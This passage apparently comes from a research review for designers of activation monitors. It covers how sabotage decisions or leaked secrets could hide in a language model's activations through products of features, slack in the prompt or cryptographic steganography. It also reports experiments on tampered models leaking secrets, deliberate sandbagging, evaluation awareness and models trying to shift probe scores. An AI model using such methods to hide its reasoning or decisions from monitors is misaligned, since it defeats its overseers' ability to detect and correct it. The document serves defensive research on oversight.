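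In October, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) re-examined the weekday circle in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They had expected that points between two days might represent the time of day if the circle were a continuous ring. Instead, they found seven separate clusters in Llama-3.1-8B. The direction representing the time of day was almost perpendicular to the plane of the circle, at 88 degrees. Moving an activation around the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it in the direction associated with early or late times changed the prediction by one or two hours. A linear probe can read both the day and the time here, so this exception is less of a problem for monitors than it first appeared.

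*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives more worrying examples. It tests whether a model's answer can be read from its activations in 72 combinations of model and task. In 61 cases, applying the model's own output layer to an earlier activation revealed the answer. One more case also required adjusting the scale and offset of each number in the activation first, and five required a small neural network. In the last five, none of these methods worked, even though adding a vector to the activations could still steer the model to the right answer. A linear probe trained on labelled examples might have succeeded in some of the last ten cases, so these results may overstate what linear monitors would miss.

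### When the label itself is a product

The way designers define bad behaviour can also create the problem. Lee and Kondor trained a monitor to flag two kinds of mistake: answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one. Whether a response is a mistake depends on the combination of request and response, as in the product example. Given one score for the request's risk and one for refusal, a linear monitor had an AUROC of 0.906, and a simple product monitor had 0.976.

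A lie has the same form, since it is a mismatch between what a model believes and what it asserts. A linear probe for lying may fail if the model represents the belief and the assertion in separate directions but never represents the mismatch.

Models often represent such combinations. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that language models commonly have directions that represent a mismatch between two features. A linear probe can use these directions, but it can also learn them by accident.

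If designers train a sabotage probe only on Python programs, it could learn a direction for "either sabotage or another language, but not both". That direction fits the data as well as one for sabotage, but gives the opposite answer on every program in another language. *Compressed Computation* finds that the combined direction needs larger weights in a small artificial network, so the usual penalty on large weights favours the sabotage direction. Training on varied examples is safer than relying on that penalty.

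### Does a model have to leave features visible?

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the architecture forces features into linear form. Attention multiplies the activations it copies by a fixed matrix, and the final layer computes token scores with another fixed matrix. If one of these matrices reads a feature as a weighted sum w·h of the activation vector h, then h must give the same sum whenever the feature has the same value. A probe with the same weights can therefore read the feature.

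This is correct, but it assumes that the model reads the feature linearly, which is most of what a designer would like to know. Saurez and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. They trained a small transformer to divide whole numbers in modular arithmetic, and replaced its linear final layer with an MLP. The model was right about 95% of the time, but a linear probe on the same activations was right only about 20%. In some other runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and linear probes succeeded.

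An ordinary transformer has an MLP in every layer, so it can read a feature nonlinearly in any of them. Attention also multiplies numbers from two activations to determine which tokens to copy from, a step that Saurez and colleagues exclude from their argument. Even linear copying can leave a feature hidden, because attention could copy both numbers in the product example from token 50 to token 900 and the decision would still depend on their product.

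The argument is strongest at the model's last activation. If sabotage comes down to writing one particular token instead of another, the difference between the two tokens' final scores is a weighted sum of that activation's entries. A linear probe can read this difference, but only just before the model acts. If either choice could be written with any of several tokens, a linear probe is no longer guaranteed to work, as work by Ravfogel and colleagues implies.

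There is also little reason to assume that present evidence would apply to a model trained against its monitor. Belrose and colleagues suggest removing concepts during training, but leave open whether a model would then learn to encode them nonlinearly. They add that the encoding could be cryptographic in the worst case.

### Checks for a designer

The check that takes the least compute is to compare the average for guilty transcripts with the average for innocent ones. With 1,000 transcripts of each kind, each average is slightly off by chance. If the 4,096 numbers vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the measured difference between the averages has a length of about 2.86 even when there is no real difference. A real difference of length 1 raises this only to about 3.03.

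Designers can test whether a length of 3.03 is unusual by shuffling the labels and repeating the measurement. Shuffled labels would typically give lengths within about 0.03 of 2.86, so 3.03 would be strong evidence of a real difference, even though it is only slightly larger. Designers should keep all the tokens from one transcript together when they shuffle, since those tokens aren't independent. A real difference may still be too small to make a useful monitor, so they should also measure a probe's accuracy on new transcripts.

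Designers should then train a linear probe at every layer. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes usually work best in the middle of a model. In one study of truthfulness, refusal and several other features, the best layer was the 15th of 28. If designers choose the best of 32 probes and test it on the same data, they will overestimate how well it works, so they need separate transcripts for the final measurement.

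The last comparison is between linear and quadratic probes, using the same transcripts, labels and layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines a similar measure, the "probe gap", as the accuracy of a small neural network minus that of a linear readout at each layer. Its linear readout is the model's own output layer, but a trained linear probe is a fairer comparison for a monitor.

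A full quadratic probe on 4,096 numbers has a weight for each of about 8.4 million products, so it can easily memorise its training data. Lee and Kondor had this problem with only 60 inputs when they probed for subject-verb agreement. Their full quadratic probes had an AUROC of at least 0.995 in training but only 0.82–0.87 on new examples. Linear probes reached 0.73–0.76, and probes that added a single product of two weighted sums to a linear score reached 0.90–0.96. Designers can test their own quadratic probe by hiding an artificial bit in saved activations, as in the product example, and checking whether the probe finds it.

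| Difference in averages | Linear probe on new data | Quadratic probe on new data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Works | No better | The label mostly lies along a direction |
| Clear | Works | Clearly better | Products contain additional evidence |
| None found | Fails | Works | The label is hidden in products |
| None found | Fails | Fails | The label is absent, in a more complex form, at other layers or tokens, or too faint for this much data |

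For the last row, designers can use the copying test described for the steganographic gap. If the copied activation makes the model sabotage a program it would otherwise have written correctly, the activation contains the decision in a form that neither probe can detect.

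## Decide what a nonlinear monitor adds

A nonlinear monitor can detect decisions that no linear probe can learn. But it needs more labelled data, and the number of combinations it might have to check quickly becomes too large for any computer. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, a sender can hide messages from every detector with realistic computing power. In the most relevant experiment on activations, making the prompts more alike restored detection, while enlarging the probe rarely helped.

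### The cost of looking for combinations

A quadratic probe can read a decision that depends on whether two numbers have the same sign. If the decision depended on the product of three signs, every quadratic probe could fail, and the designers would have to look at triples of numbers. The table shows what it would take to search for a single product.

| Numbers multiplied together | Possible products of 4,096 numbers | Labelled examples needed |
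|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.4 million | about 3,300 |
| 3 | 11.4 billion | about 4,800 |
| 4 | 11.7 trillion | about 6,200 |
| 10 | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | about 14,000 |

The last column shows roughly how many examples it takes to tell the right product from the wrong product that happens to match the label best. It assumes that the right product matches the label 55% of the time and that the others match it only by chance. The number of examples grows slowly, so the main obstacle to this kind of search is computation. A computer can check 11.4 billion triples, but 10²⁹ products are too many to check one at a time.

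A real decision is more likely to depend on products of weighted sums than on products of single entries. A probe with a separate weight for every product of entries can represent both, but the more weights it has, the more likely it is to memorise its training data. A probe with a weight for every triple of entries would have 11.4 billion weights, more than the 8-billion-parameter model it monitors.

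A small neural network has far fewer weights, but training has to find the right combination. If the decision is the product of ten independent signs, a network that has found nine of them still does no better than guessing, so its training loss barely reflects how close it is.

Noise makes high-order combinations even harder to read. Suppose a monitor reads each sign correctly 75% of the time, with independent errors. It gets the product of two signs right 62.5% of the time, the product of three 56.3%, and the product of ten 50.05%. Each extra sign roughly quadruples the number of examples needed. Noise in the activations themselves also affects the model's later layers, so noise helps the model hide information only if the monitor gets noisier readings than those layers do, for example because it rounds or averages the activations.

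Running a quadratic probe takes about 34 million arithmetic operations per activation, only 0.2% of the roughly 16 billion that an 8-billion-parameter model uses to process one token. Its gains over a linear probe on ordinary tasks have been small so far, so the main reason to use one is to detect payloads that a linear probe would miss.

### Messages that no practical warden can detect

More computing power doesn't guarantee detection either. In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn considered a warden with a realistic amount of computing time, instead of Cachin's ideal one. They called a scheme secure if no such warden can tell hidden messages from innocent covers noticeably better than by guessing. They proved that secure schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way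 functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes they do.

In the basic method, Alice and Bob share a key that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible letter, in a pattern that looks random to anyone without the key. Alice encrypts her message, then sends the result one bit at a time. To send a 1, she drafts ordinary letters until she writes one that the key maps to 1, which takes two drafts on average. Willie sees a letter that Alice could just as well have written with no message to hide.

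The KL divergence between innocent letters and letters with a hidden message can be large even when no practical detector does better than guessing, because only a warden with unlimited time could try every key. Perfectly secure steganography makes the divergence zero, so even that warden can't detect the message.

If one-way functions exist, no class of efficient monitors can catch every possible payload, no matter how nonlinear the monitors are. But this theorem describes what a sender could do, and a trained network differs from that sender in several ways.

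Willie doesn't have Alice's key, but a model's owner has the weights that the later layers use to read a payload. The theorem is more relevant when the receiver is a person outside the model who has their own key. Alice also needs to draw many covers, but a model can't redraw its activations. In the journal version, Hopper and colleagues show that secure steganography requires the ability to sample from the channel.

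Training is also unlikely to produce a cipher by accident. It improves a network in small steps, and a partly learned cipher is usually useless to the receiver. A model that had to learn the product of ten signs would have the same difficulty as the probe, because nine of the signs would give its later layers no information about the product. This makes simple combinations more likely than cryptographic ones, although nobody has proved that training can't produce a cipher.

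Someone who tampers with a model can choose a scheme and teach it to the model instead of waiting for one to emerge during training. An organisation that downloads a model from a source it doesn't trust should therefore take the theorem more seriously than one that trained its own.

### Synergy

*Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct theory of how a payload could hide in activations. It studies models that someone has tampered with to make them leak a secret from the prompt through innocent-looking answers. An accomplice who knows the code can read the secret in the published text, while the model's owner tries to detect it in the activations.

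Their central concept is synergy, which is information that is visible only when two things are read together. Let I(S; A) stand for mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing A reduces an ideal reader's uncertainty about S. For two sources A and N,

synergy = I(S; A, N) − I(S; A) − I(S; N)

In the two-sign example, each sign alone gives 0 bits of information about the sabotage decision and the pair gives 1 bit, so the synergy is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. If both signs were copies of the decision, the synergy would be 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit, because the second copy would be redundant.

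Westphal and colleagues divide an activation into two parts. The content part, A, determines what the answer is about. The slack part, N, depends only on slack in the prompt, such as whether the user wrote "large" or "big". S is the secret, and C is the visible content of the answer.

H(S | C) is the uncertainty about the secret, in bits, for someone who knows only the content. Someone who can decode the answer has at most δ bits of uncertainty, so a small δ means the secret gets through reliably.

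### The two slack theorems

The first theorem assumes that the secret has no connection with the wording of the prompt. It also assumes that, for any given content, the content part has the same distribution as in the original model, whatever the secret is. A warden who sees only that part then learns nothing about the secret. Under these conditions,

synergy between A and N ≥ H(S | C) − δ

If the payload is absent from the content part, the model must have combined it with slack. The slack part alone contains no information about the secret, and the content part contains none beyond what C gives. The two parts jointly leave at most δ bits of uncertainty about the secret, so at least H(S | C) − δ bits must come from reading them together.

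The secrets in their experiment are strings of four characters, each with 95 possible values. A string is 32 bits long, but there are only about 81 million possible strings, so the uncertainty is 26.3 bits. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, transmitted 98.7% of the bits correctly, so δ is at most about 3.2 bits. If the theorem's assumptions held exactly, at least 23 bits of the secret would have to be synergistic.

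The second theorem covers what happens when there is too little slack. Let P be the distribution of the content part in the tampered model and P₀ its distribution in the original. If the secret still gets through and

H(N | A, C) < H(S | C) − δ

then, for some secrets s and contents c,

D( P(A | S = s, C = c) ‖ P₀(A | C = c) ) > 0

When the slack is smaller than the payload, the payload has to show up in the content part. The proof also gives a minimum for how much shows:

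I(S; A | C) ≥ H(S | C) − δ − H(N | A, C)

With 10 bits of slack, at least 13 of the 23 bits would be visible in the content part. For a simpler case, suppose the second sign in the two-sign example depends on the wording of the prompt. If every prompt has the same wording, that sign never changes, so a linear probe can read the decision from the first sign alone.

The theorem is much less helpful for catching a one-bit intention, such as a decision to sabotage. Hiding 23 bits takes as much slack as 23 independent choices between equally common synonyms provide, but hiding one bit takes only one such choice. To expose the decision, designers would have to remove almost all the variation in wording, so standardised prompts are better suited to finding long secrets.

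These theorems concern a warden who sees only the content part, but a real probe reads the whole activation. An ideal detector that read both parts could recover all but δ bits of the secret, and Westphal and colleagues acknowledge that their condition doesn't limit such a detector. Any practical protection for the secret comes from how many examples and how much computation a probe needs to learn how to combine the parts. The division into two parts is also an idealisation, and the proofs don't provide a way to separate them in a real activation.

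### A test with fixed prompts

The earlier paper *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) found that statistics of the output text detected this kind of leak poorly, because ordinary fine-tuning changes them too. Linear probes on the later layers worked better, recovering secrets with up to 33% higher accuracy in tampered models than in the originals.

The newer experiment used five open models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Phi-4-14B, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers knew the secret in each prompt and trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict it from the activations. They flagged a model if a probe predicted the secrets better than it did for the untampered original at every layer they examined. They set the thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate.

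Among the first versions of the five tampered models, the linear probe missed only Qwen3-14B and the neural network missed only Llama-3.1-8B. Together they flagged all five, which is a reason to run both kinds of monitor.

On varied prompts, neither probe flagged any of the later versions. Widening the neural network made only Phi-4-14B detectable, and only at very large widths.

The researchers then applied the second theorem by removing slack. They wrote prompts to a single template, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", and changed only the words in brackets. Each test used 2,000 prompts, and the researchers increased the number that followed the template from 250 to 2,000. As more prompts followed it, the probes' scores for the tampered models separated from those for the originals. Both the linear and the nonlinear probes again detected all five models.

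The probes had regained their accuracy, but the models transmitted between 97.9% and 99.0% of the payload bits correctly on the template prompts, almost the same as before.

The comparison with the original models is essential because, when only the secret in the prompt changed, probes could read a lot about it even in those models. An honest model also keeps traces of its prompt, and they are easier to detect when nothing else varies. For the same reason, the template test doesn't prove that the secret was hidden in the slack. Fixed wording removes ordinary variation that could obscure any signal, which may explain part of the improvement.

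Westphal and colleagues stress that their setting is narrow. They tested one way of leaking one kind of secret, with an untampered model available for comparison. Designers looking for an unknown payload would have no labels to train on. The detection rule is also cautious because it requires every layer to exceed its threshold. Requiring only one layer might have caught more models but also raised more false alarms. Still, repeating an evaluation on fixed-template prompts takes little work and can reveal payloads that a larger probe misses.

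### Monitors that describe activations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a short English description, so unlike a probe, it doesn't need labelled examples of what it should detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method.

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the monitored model. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes four or five short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the squared error small. The usual measure of success is

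fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

NLAs for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score from always guessing the mean activation.

The NLA's descriptions can point to causes nobody thought to ask about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to the user as a Russian speaker long before the answer began. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

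The team also used an NLA to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and had another model check whether any of the NLA's descriptions at those tokens mentioned being tested. More than 5% of transcripts had such a description on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 evaluations the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4% (two of 50), and both sessions were about designing evaluations.

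Rewriting the tests to look more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that this doesn't show that the model believes it is being tested. An activation that represented only artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. The distinction matters to designers who want to know why a model behaves differently in tests, but not for a monitor that only has to detect the difference.

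### What a reconstruction score can miss

The reconstruction score gives an NLA little reward for mentioning a faint payload. In the earlier estimate, 413 bits fit into a signal of 1.2% of a standard deviation per number. This signal accounts for about 0.014% of the variance, so describing it perfectly would barely change the score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it possible in principle for an NLA to read nonlinear information, but training may not encourage it to report a payload hidden in a product. Under squared error, the best guess at an activation is the average of all the activations that fit the description. In the two-sign example, that average is the same whether or not the model plans sabotage, so adding "this model plans sabotage" to an otherwise uninformative description would earn no reward. The NLA could still reveal the decision by describing both signs.

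*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) proposes a remedy called Flow-NLA. It rewards a description for predicting the whole distribution of activations that fit it, so two cases with the same average can receive different rewards. In tests on three open model families, Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness from ordinary NLA training while limiting the growth in unsupported details.

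Designers also can't assume that every statement in the descriptions is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the text the model had read. Claims were more likely to be true if they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or if they recurred across several tokens.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) audited an NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time and measuring the effect on reconstruction. The change made a clear difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound, because a similar check found a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. If the audit missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7%.

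An NLA can also leave out information that is present in the activations. In one of Dingeto's small artificial models, probes read certain facts with 55–72% accuracy, but the NLA's descriptions included them correctly only 15–26% of the time. A description that doesn't mention sabotage is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't planning any.

The two halves of an NLA could develop a private code, in which the reconstructor interprets words differently from a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly. But Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial models, where the reconstruction depended on false statements. A false statement is still false after translation, so the French test could miss this kind of code.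 A better check is to give the descriptions to a separately trained reconstructor, which made far less use of the false statements in Dingeto's experiments.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them, such as "Is the model aware that this is a test?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used about a million examples to train oracles to answer questions about a text or predict nearby words from activations alone. Training one for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on a single H100 chip.

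The oracles were tested on models that keep secrets. In a game called Taboo, a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On another task, in which a model follows a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method of this kind scored 52%.

These monitors use far more compute than probes. The table gives approximate figures for an 8-billion-parameter model, which itself uses about 16 billion operations per token.

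| Monitor | Operations to read one activation | Needs labelled examples of the payload |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 8,000 | Yes |
| Quadratic probe | 34 million | Yes |
| Activation oracle (30-token question, one-word answer) | 500 billion | No |
| NLA (500-token description) | 8 trillion | No |

Describing every token of a 1,000-token transcript would require generating about 500,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider their method impractical for more than around 10,000 tokens of a transcript. Describing only a sample of tokens takes less compute but can miss things. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, descriptions of 50 random tokens revealed evaluation awareness less often than the model's written text did, because the relevant passage was short.

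*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles often give answers too vague to check, and give confident but made-up details when pressed. Many of their apparent successes may come from "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and answers from that. A monitor that does only this has no advantage over one that reads the text directly.

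*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes two ways to get more information from an oracle. One, for yes-or-no questions, is to set a threshold on the difference between the oracle's scores for "yes" and "no" instead of accepting its answer. On a test for flattery, an oracle that nearly always answered "no" was right only 50% of the time, but the score difference had an AUROC of 0.83.

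The other is to ask the same question ten times and keep only the answers on which at least eight attempts agree. When Bauer and colleagues did this for secret words, 94.3% of the answers they kept were right, compared with 46.6% of single answers, but they got an answer in only 19.4% of cases. This method suits an investigation better than a monitor that has to judge every transcript.

Oracles given extra training on specific tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. Designers who have labelled examples should therefore start with a probe. Oracles and NLAs are more useful for suggesting what to look for when there are no labels.

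### Blind spots in the reader

One might expect an oracle trained on a particular model's activations to be especially good at reading that model. In July, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, and then trained an oracle on the activations of each version. On models that gave hints and had learned only the word game, the results were:

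| Oracle's training activations came from | Hidden word named correctly |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

The failure was specific to the word. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", oracles trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. Oracles trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

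The information had reached the oracle, since a linear probe on the oracle's own activations could still identify the word far better than chance. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 gave the largest and most consistent improvement in the probability it assigned to the right word. A likely explanation is that the word was present throughout the oracle's training, so the oracle learned to treat it as background.

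This complicates the earlier suggestion to build monitors from the model they watch. A related model may be better at decoding a payload, but training it on activations that always contain the payload may teach it to ignore that payload. This doesn't always happen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an NLA from a model with a hidden objective, and the NLA still helped uncover that objective. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one base model and five words, and the effect was smaller in models trained to refuse questions about the word.

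The safest choice is to train the oracle on activations from before the suspect training. This is possible when the concern is a recent round of fine-tuning, but not if the model acquired the behaviour during its original training, because then there is no clean version to use. Designers can still look for a blind spot by comparing the oracle's answers with those of a linear probe on its internal activations, but this again requires labelled examples.

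## Check whether present models can control their own activations

Open models can barely hide from an activation monitor by their own effort. In the most careful experiment so far, three of ten models could change a score computed from their activations without changing any words, but by less than 2 points on a 100-point scale. None learned to lower a safety monitor's score. However, almost every model can bring a concept into its activations on request, and this ability grows during ordinary training. Training or tampering can also change a model's weights so that it hides information, even if it can't deliberately control its activations.

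### Neurofeedback with labelled sentences

In neurofeedback, people watch a live measure of their brain activity, such as a circle that grows and shrinks with it, and learn by trial and error to change that activity. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tried a version of this on Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters and on Qwen 2.5 models.

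Researchers chose a direction in one layer's activations. They took first-person sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour and labelled each one 1 or 0 according to where its average activation lay along that direction. After seeing up to 256 labelled examples, the model had to imitate one of the two labels. The prompt did not explain what the labels measured.

In a task called explicit control, the model wrote a new sentence. In implicit control, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen sentence as the model's reply, so the model could affect only how it processed the words.

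The models succeeded at explicit control. The effect was largest for a direction that a probe had learned to separate moral sentences from immoral ones, and smallest for directions that account for little of the variation in activations. Implicit control was much weaker, and close to zero in the early layers. Both kinds were generally stronger in deeper layers and larger models. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote its own sentences, it could sometimes push its activations beyond their usual range.

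However, the models were poor at targeting specific directions. Prompts that targeted one of the main directions of variation usually moved activations along it less effectively than prompts that targeted something else. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that monitors should rely on directions that models control poorly.

### Repeating one sentence for 50 turns

In September, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) offered a simpler explanation. A model that has seen kind sentences labeled 1 can write another kind sentence, and the words themselves will move its activations in the "moral" direction. Anyone who read the examples could write such a sentence without access to the activations. Writing the reply for the model doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may still be planning a kind sentence, and its activations on the supplied words may reflect that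 plan.

Aoki and colleagues therefore told four models (Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen3 8B and 32B) to repeat one sentence exactly for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100, based on a linear probe for sentiment, morality or truth. Its task was to maximise the score without knowing what the score measured.

Each sentence went through three sessions, one that rewarded a high probe output, one that rewarded a low output, and one that gave random scores. A model that could control the output would raise it when high values earned points and lower it when low values did. In the sentiment test at the middle layer, the output rose in all three sessions.

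The team made 120 comparisons, covering three datasets, four models, five layers and two measures (the probe's output and the model's own description of the sentence). The two kinds of reward produced a significant difference in the right direction in 45 of them. This happened in 24 of 40 comparisons for sentiment but 8 of 40 for truth, and in 19 of 30 for Qwen3-8B but 6 of 30 for Qwen3-32B. Every effect was smaller than half a standard deviation.

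Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models show no reliable control. That fairly describes effects this small and inconsistent, but 45 successes out of 120 is far more than chance would produce, so the experiment doesn't show that control is absent.

### One model writes, another supplies the score

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that separates skill with words from access to activations. A "writer" model produces sentences for a "subject" model to read, and the subject's activations determine the score. If access to its own activations helps a model, it should score higher when it writes for itself than when an equally skilled model writes for it.

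The team used 42 scores. Six came from probes for familiar concepts, and they designed the other 36 to be hard to guess from the text. One of those measured how sharply the activations turn from one token to the next.

Scores also drift for reasons unrelated to the feedback, since the conversation gets longer. For each real session, the team ran one or more control sessions with random scores, and calculated

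control effect = average score with real feedback − average score with random feedback

objective difference = control effect when told to raise the score − control effect when told to lower it

Suppose real feedback raises the score by 3 points more than random feedback does, whichever instruction the model receives. The objective difference is then 3 − 3 = 0, and the test correctly finds no control. If the effect is +2 points under the instruction to raise the score and −1 under the instruction to lower it, the objective difference is 2 − (−1) = 3.

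The writing experiment tested five models in every pairing of writer and subject. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points in the instructed direction, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. The other three models had moved theirs by at most a point in either direction.

However, the two successful models moved other models' scores about as far as their own. For a more exact comparison, Baldelli and colleagues predicted each model's effect on itself by adding the average effect, the writer's skill and how easily the subject's scores move. If these were 5, 8 and 3 points, for instance, the prediction would be 16, and only a result above 16 would suggest that the model had used its own activations. No model significantly exceeded its prediction.

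Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B could not change any model's scores, including those of Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B. So at least part of the 24 points came from finding the right sentences, as Aoki and colleagues had suspected.

### What a fixed sentence leaves

In the second experiment, the researchers removed the model's choice of words by filling in the same sentence as its reply for 30 turns. They used 40 sentences in all and tested ten models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. Sessions with the same instructions and sentence therefore differed only in the scores in the conversation.

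| Model | Objective difference after 30 turns, in points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.4 |
| The other seven | within 0.2 of zero |

The effect in the two Qwen models appeared within a few turns and lasted. Telling them how the score worked made no difference. Gemma-4-31B showed an effect at turn 30 only when it was told how the score worked.

These figures help reconcile the two earlier studies. Ji-An and colleagues measured a large effect that came at least partly from wording. Aoki and colleagues removed the influence of wording and found little effect, partly because they tested models that seem to have little control. Qwen3-32B did poorly in both fixed-sentence studies. The earlier one included none of the three models that showed control.

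On this scale, 100 points separate the 1st and 99th percentiles of ordinary sentences. If the scores follow a bell curve, one standard deviation is about 21 points, so 1.8 points is about 0.08 standard deviations. If guilty transcripts score 3 standard deviations above innocent ones on average, and a monitor's threshold flags 1% of innocent transcripts, the monitor catches 75% of guilty ones. If the model could lower its score by 0.08 standard deviations, the monitor would still catch 72%. A reduction of half a standard deviation, the upper limit in the results of Aoki and colleagues, would lower that to 57%.

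The 1.8 points are an average over 42 scores, and control over some of them may be stronger.

### No success against safety monitors

Baldelli and colleagues then repeated the fixed-sentence experiment with monitors for truthfulness, deceptiveness, negative sentiment, negative emotion, immoral actions and formal style. The monitors' AUROCs on new data ranged from 0.71 to 0.97, and deceptiveness was the hardest to detect. For each monitor, the researchers used fixed sentences that it flagged, such as a false statement for the truthfulness monitor.

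Of eight models, only Qwen3.5-27B had a positive objective difference, about one point. The difference came from raising the score, which rose slightly compared with the control sessions even when the model was instructed to lower it. Three other models shifted by as much as one point in the wrong direction, mostly when they had information about what the monitor detected.

Letting the models reason in writing before the fixed sentence didn't help. The results became noisier, and no model kept a positive difference over ten turns when the team averaged the six monitors. When Qwen3.5-27B didn't know what the score measured, it did show a significant positive difference on the truthfulness monitor from the second turn onwards. With so many combinations of model, monitor and instruction, this result could be a coincidence, but the experiment is worth repeating.

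*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports a test with actual misbehaviour. Two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were told to give wrong answers on purpose to questions about dangerous knowledge, and to hide this. They did this on more than 90% of the questions. Asking them to suppress any internal sign of deception didn't make a deception probe perform worse at any layer, beyond random variation.

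Ordinary drift may be a more urgent problem for monitor designers. Over a session, the monitors' scores on an unchanged sentence drifted by tens of points, whether the feedback was real or random. That is far more than any model changed its scores by trying. A threshold set on short conversations may therefore give quite different error rates in long ones, even if the model hides nothing.

### Told to think about bread

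In a different kind of experiment, researchers tell the model which concept to think about. The design comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), where the model copies a sentence while following an instruction to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word.

In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters, using 50 neutral sentences and ten harmless concepts, such as bread, milk and volcanoes. To find the direction for bread, they subtracted the average activation for 99 unrelated words from the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread". They measured how far each activation lay along that direction while the model copied a sentence.

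Most models can easily think about a concept on request. Compared with copying without any such instruction, the concept's measured strength rose by an average of 0.7 to 16 standard deviations, depending on the model, and the two GPT-OSS models had the smallest increases. Most models could also adjust the strength, which usually rose in order when the instruction asked for intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4. Kowalski and colleagues point out that a model with this skill might be able to hold a signal just below a monitor's threshold.

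Telling a model not to think about a concept mostly returned the concept's reading to the level it would have had without any mention of it. In 24 of the 25 models, the best layer's reading was within about 0.6 standard deviations of that level. In Gemma 4 31B, it was 1.45 standard deviations below.

The team also tested four kinds of monitor, which read only the activations on the copied sentence. One was the J-lens, an Anthropic method that lists the words a model is ready to output.

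| Monitor | Detects the concept when the model should think about it | Detects it when the model should not |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes with a 1% false alarm rate (nine models) | Nearly always, except in the two newest architectures | 5–21% of trials |
| J-lens, top ten words (13 models) | 76–99% of trials in nine models | Under 10% in 11 models |
| Natural language autoencoder (Gemma 3 27B) | 32% | 0 of 500 |

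The fourth monitor, an activation oracle, gave similar results. Its confidence that the model was thinking about the concept stayed at or near the usual level after the model was told not to think about it.

Baldelli and colleagues write that suppression makes probes miss most trials in this study. Elsewhere they describe the same result as returning the concept to the level of something never mentioned, which is slightly too strong. If nothing remained of the concept, the probes would flag 1% of trials, but they flag 5–21%.

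That remainder would add up over repeated trials. If trials were independent, a probe that flags 21% of trials would raise at least one alarm in ten trials 91% of the time, and a probe that flags 5% would do so 40% of the time. With no instruction, the chance of at least one alarm would be about 10%.

### Why a missed concept may not be a hidden one

These missed detections are weaker evidence of concealment than they seem. A model can copy a sentence about a bus without any information about bread, so a probe that detects no bread may be correct. In the terms of the prisoners' problem, the experiment has no payload, because nothing the model does later depends on the concept. In the Qwen3 experiment, the deliberate wrong answers did depend on an internal state, and the probe still worked.

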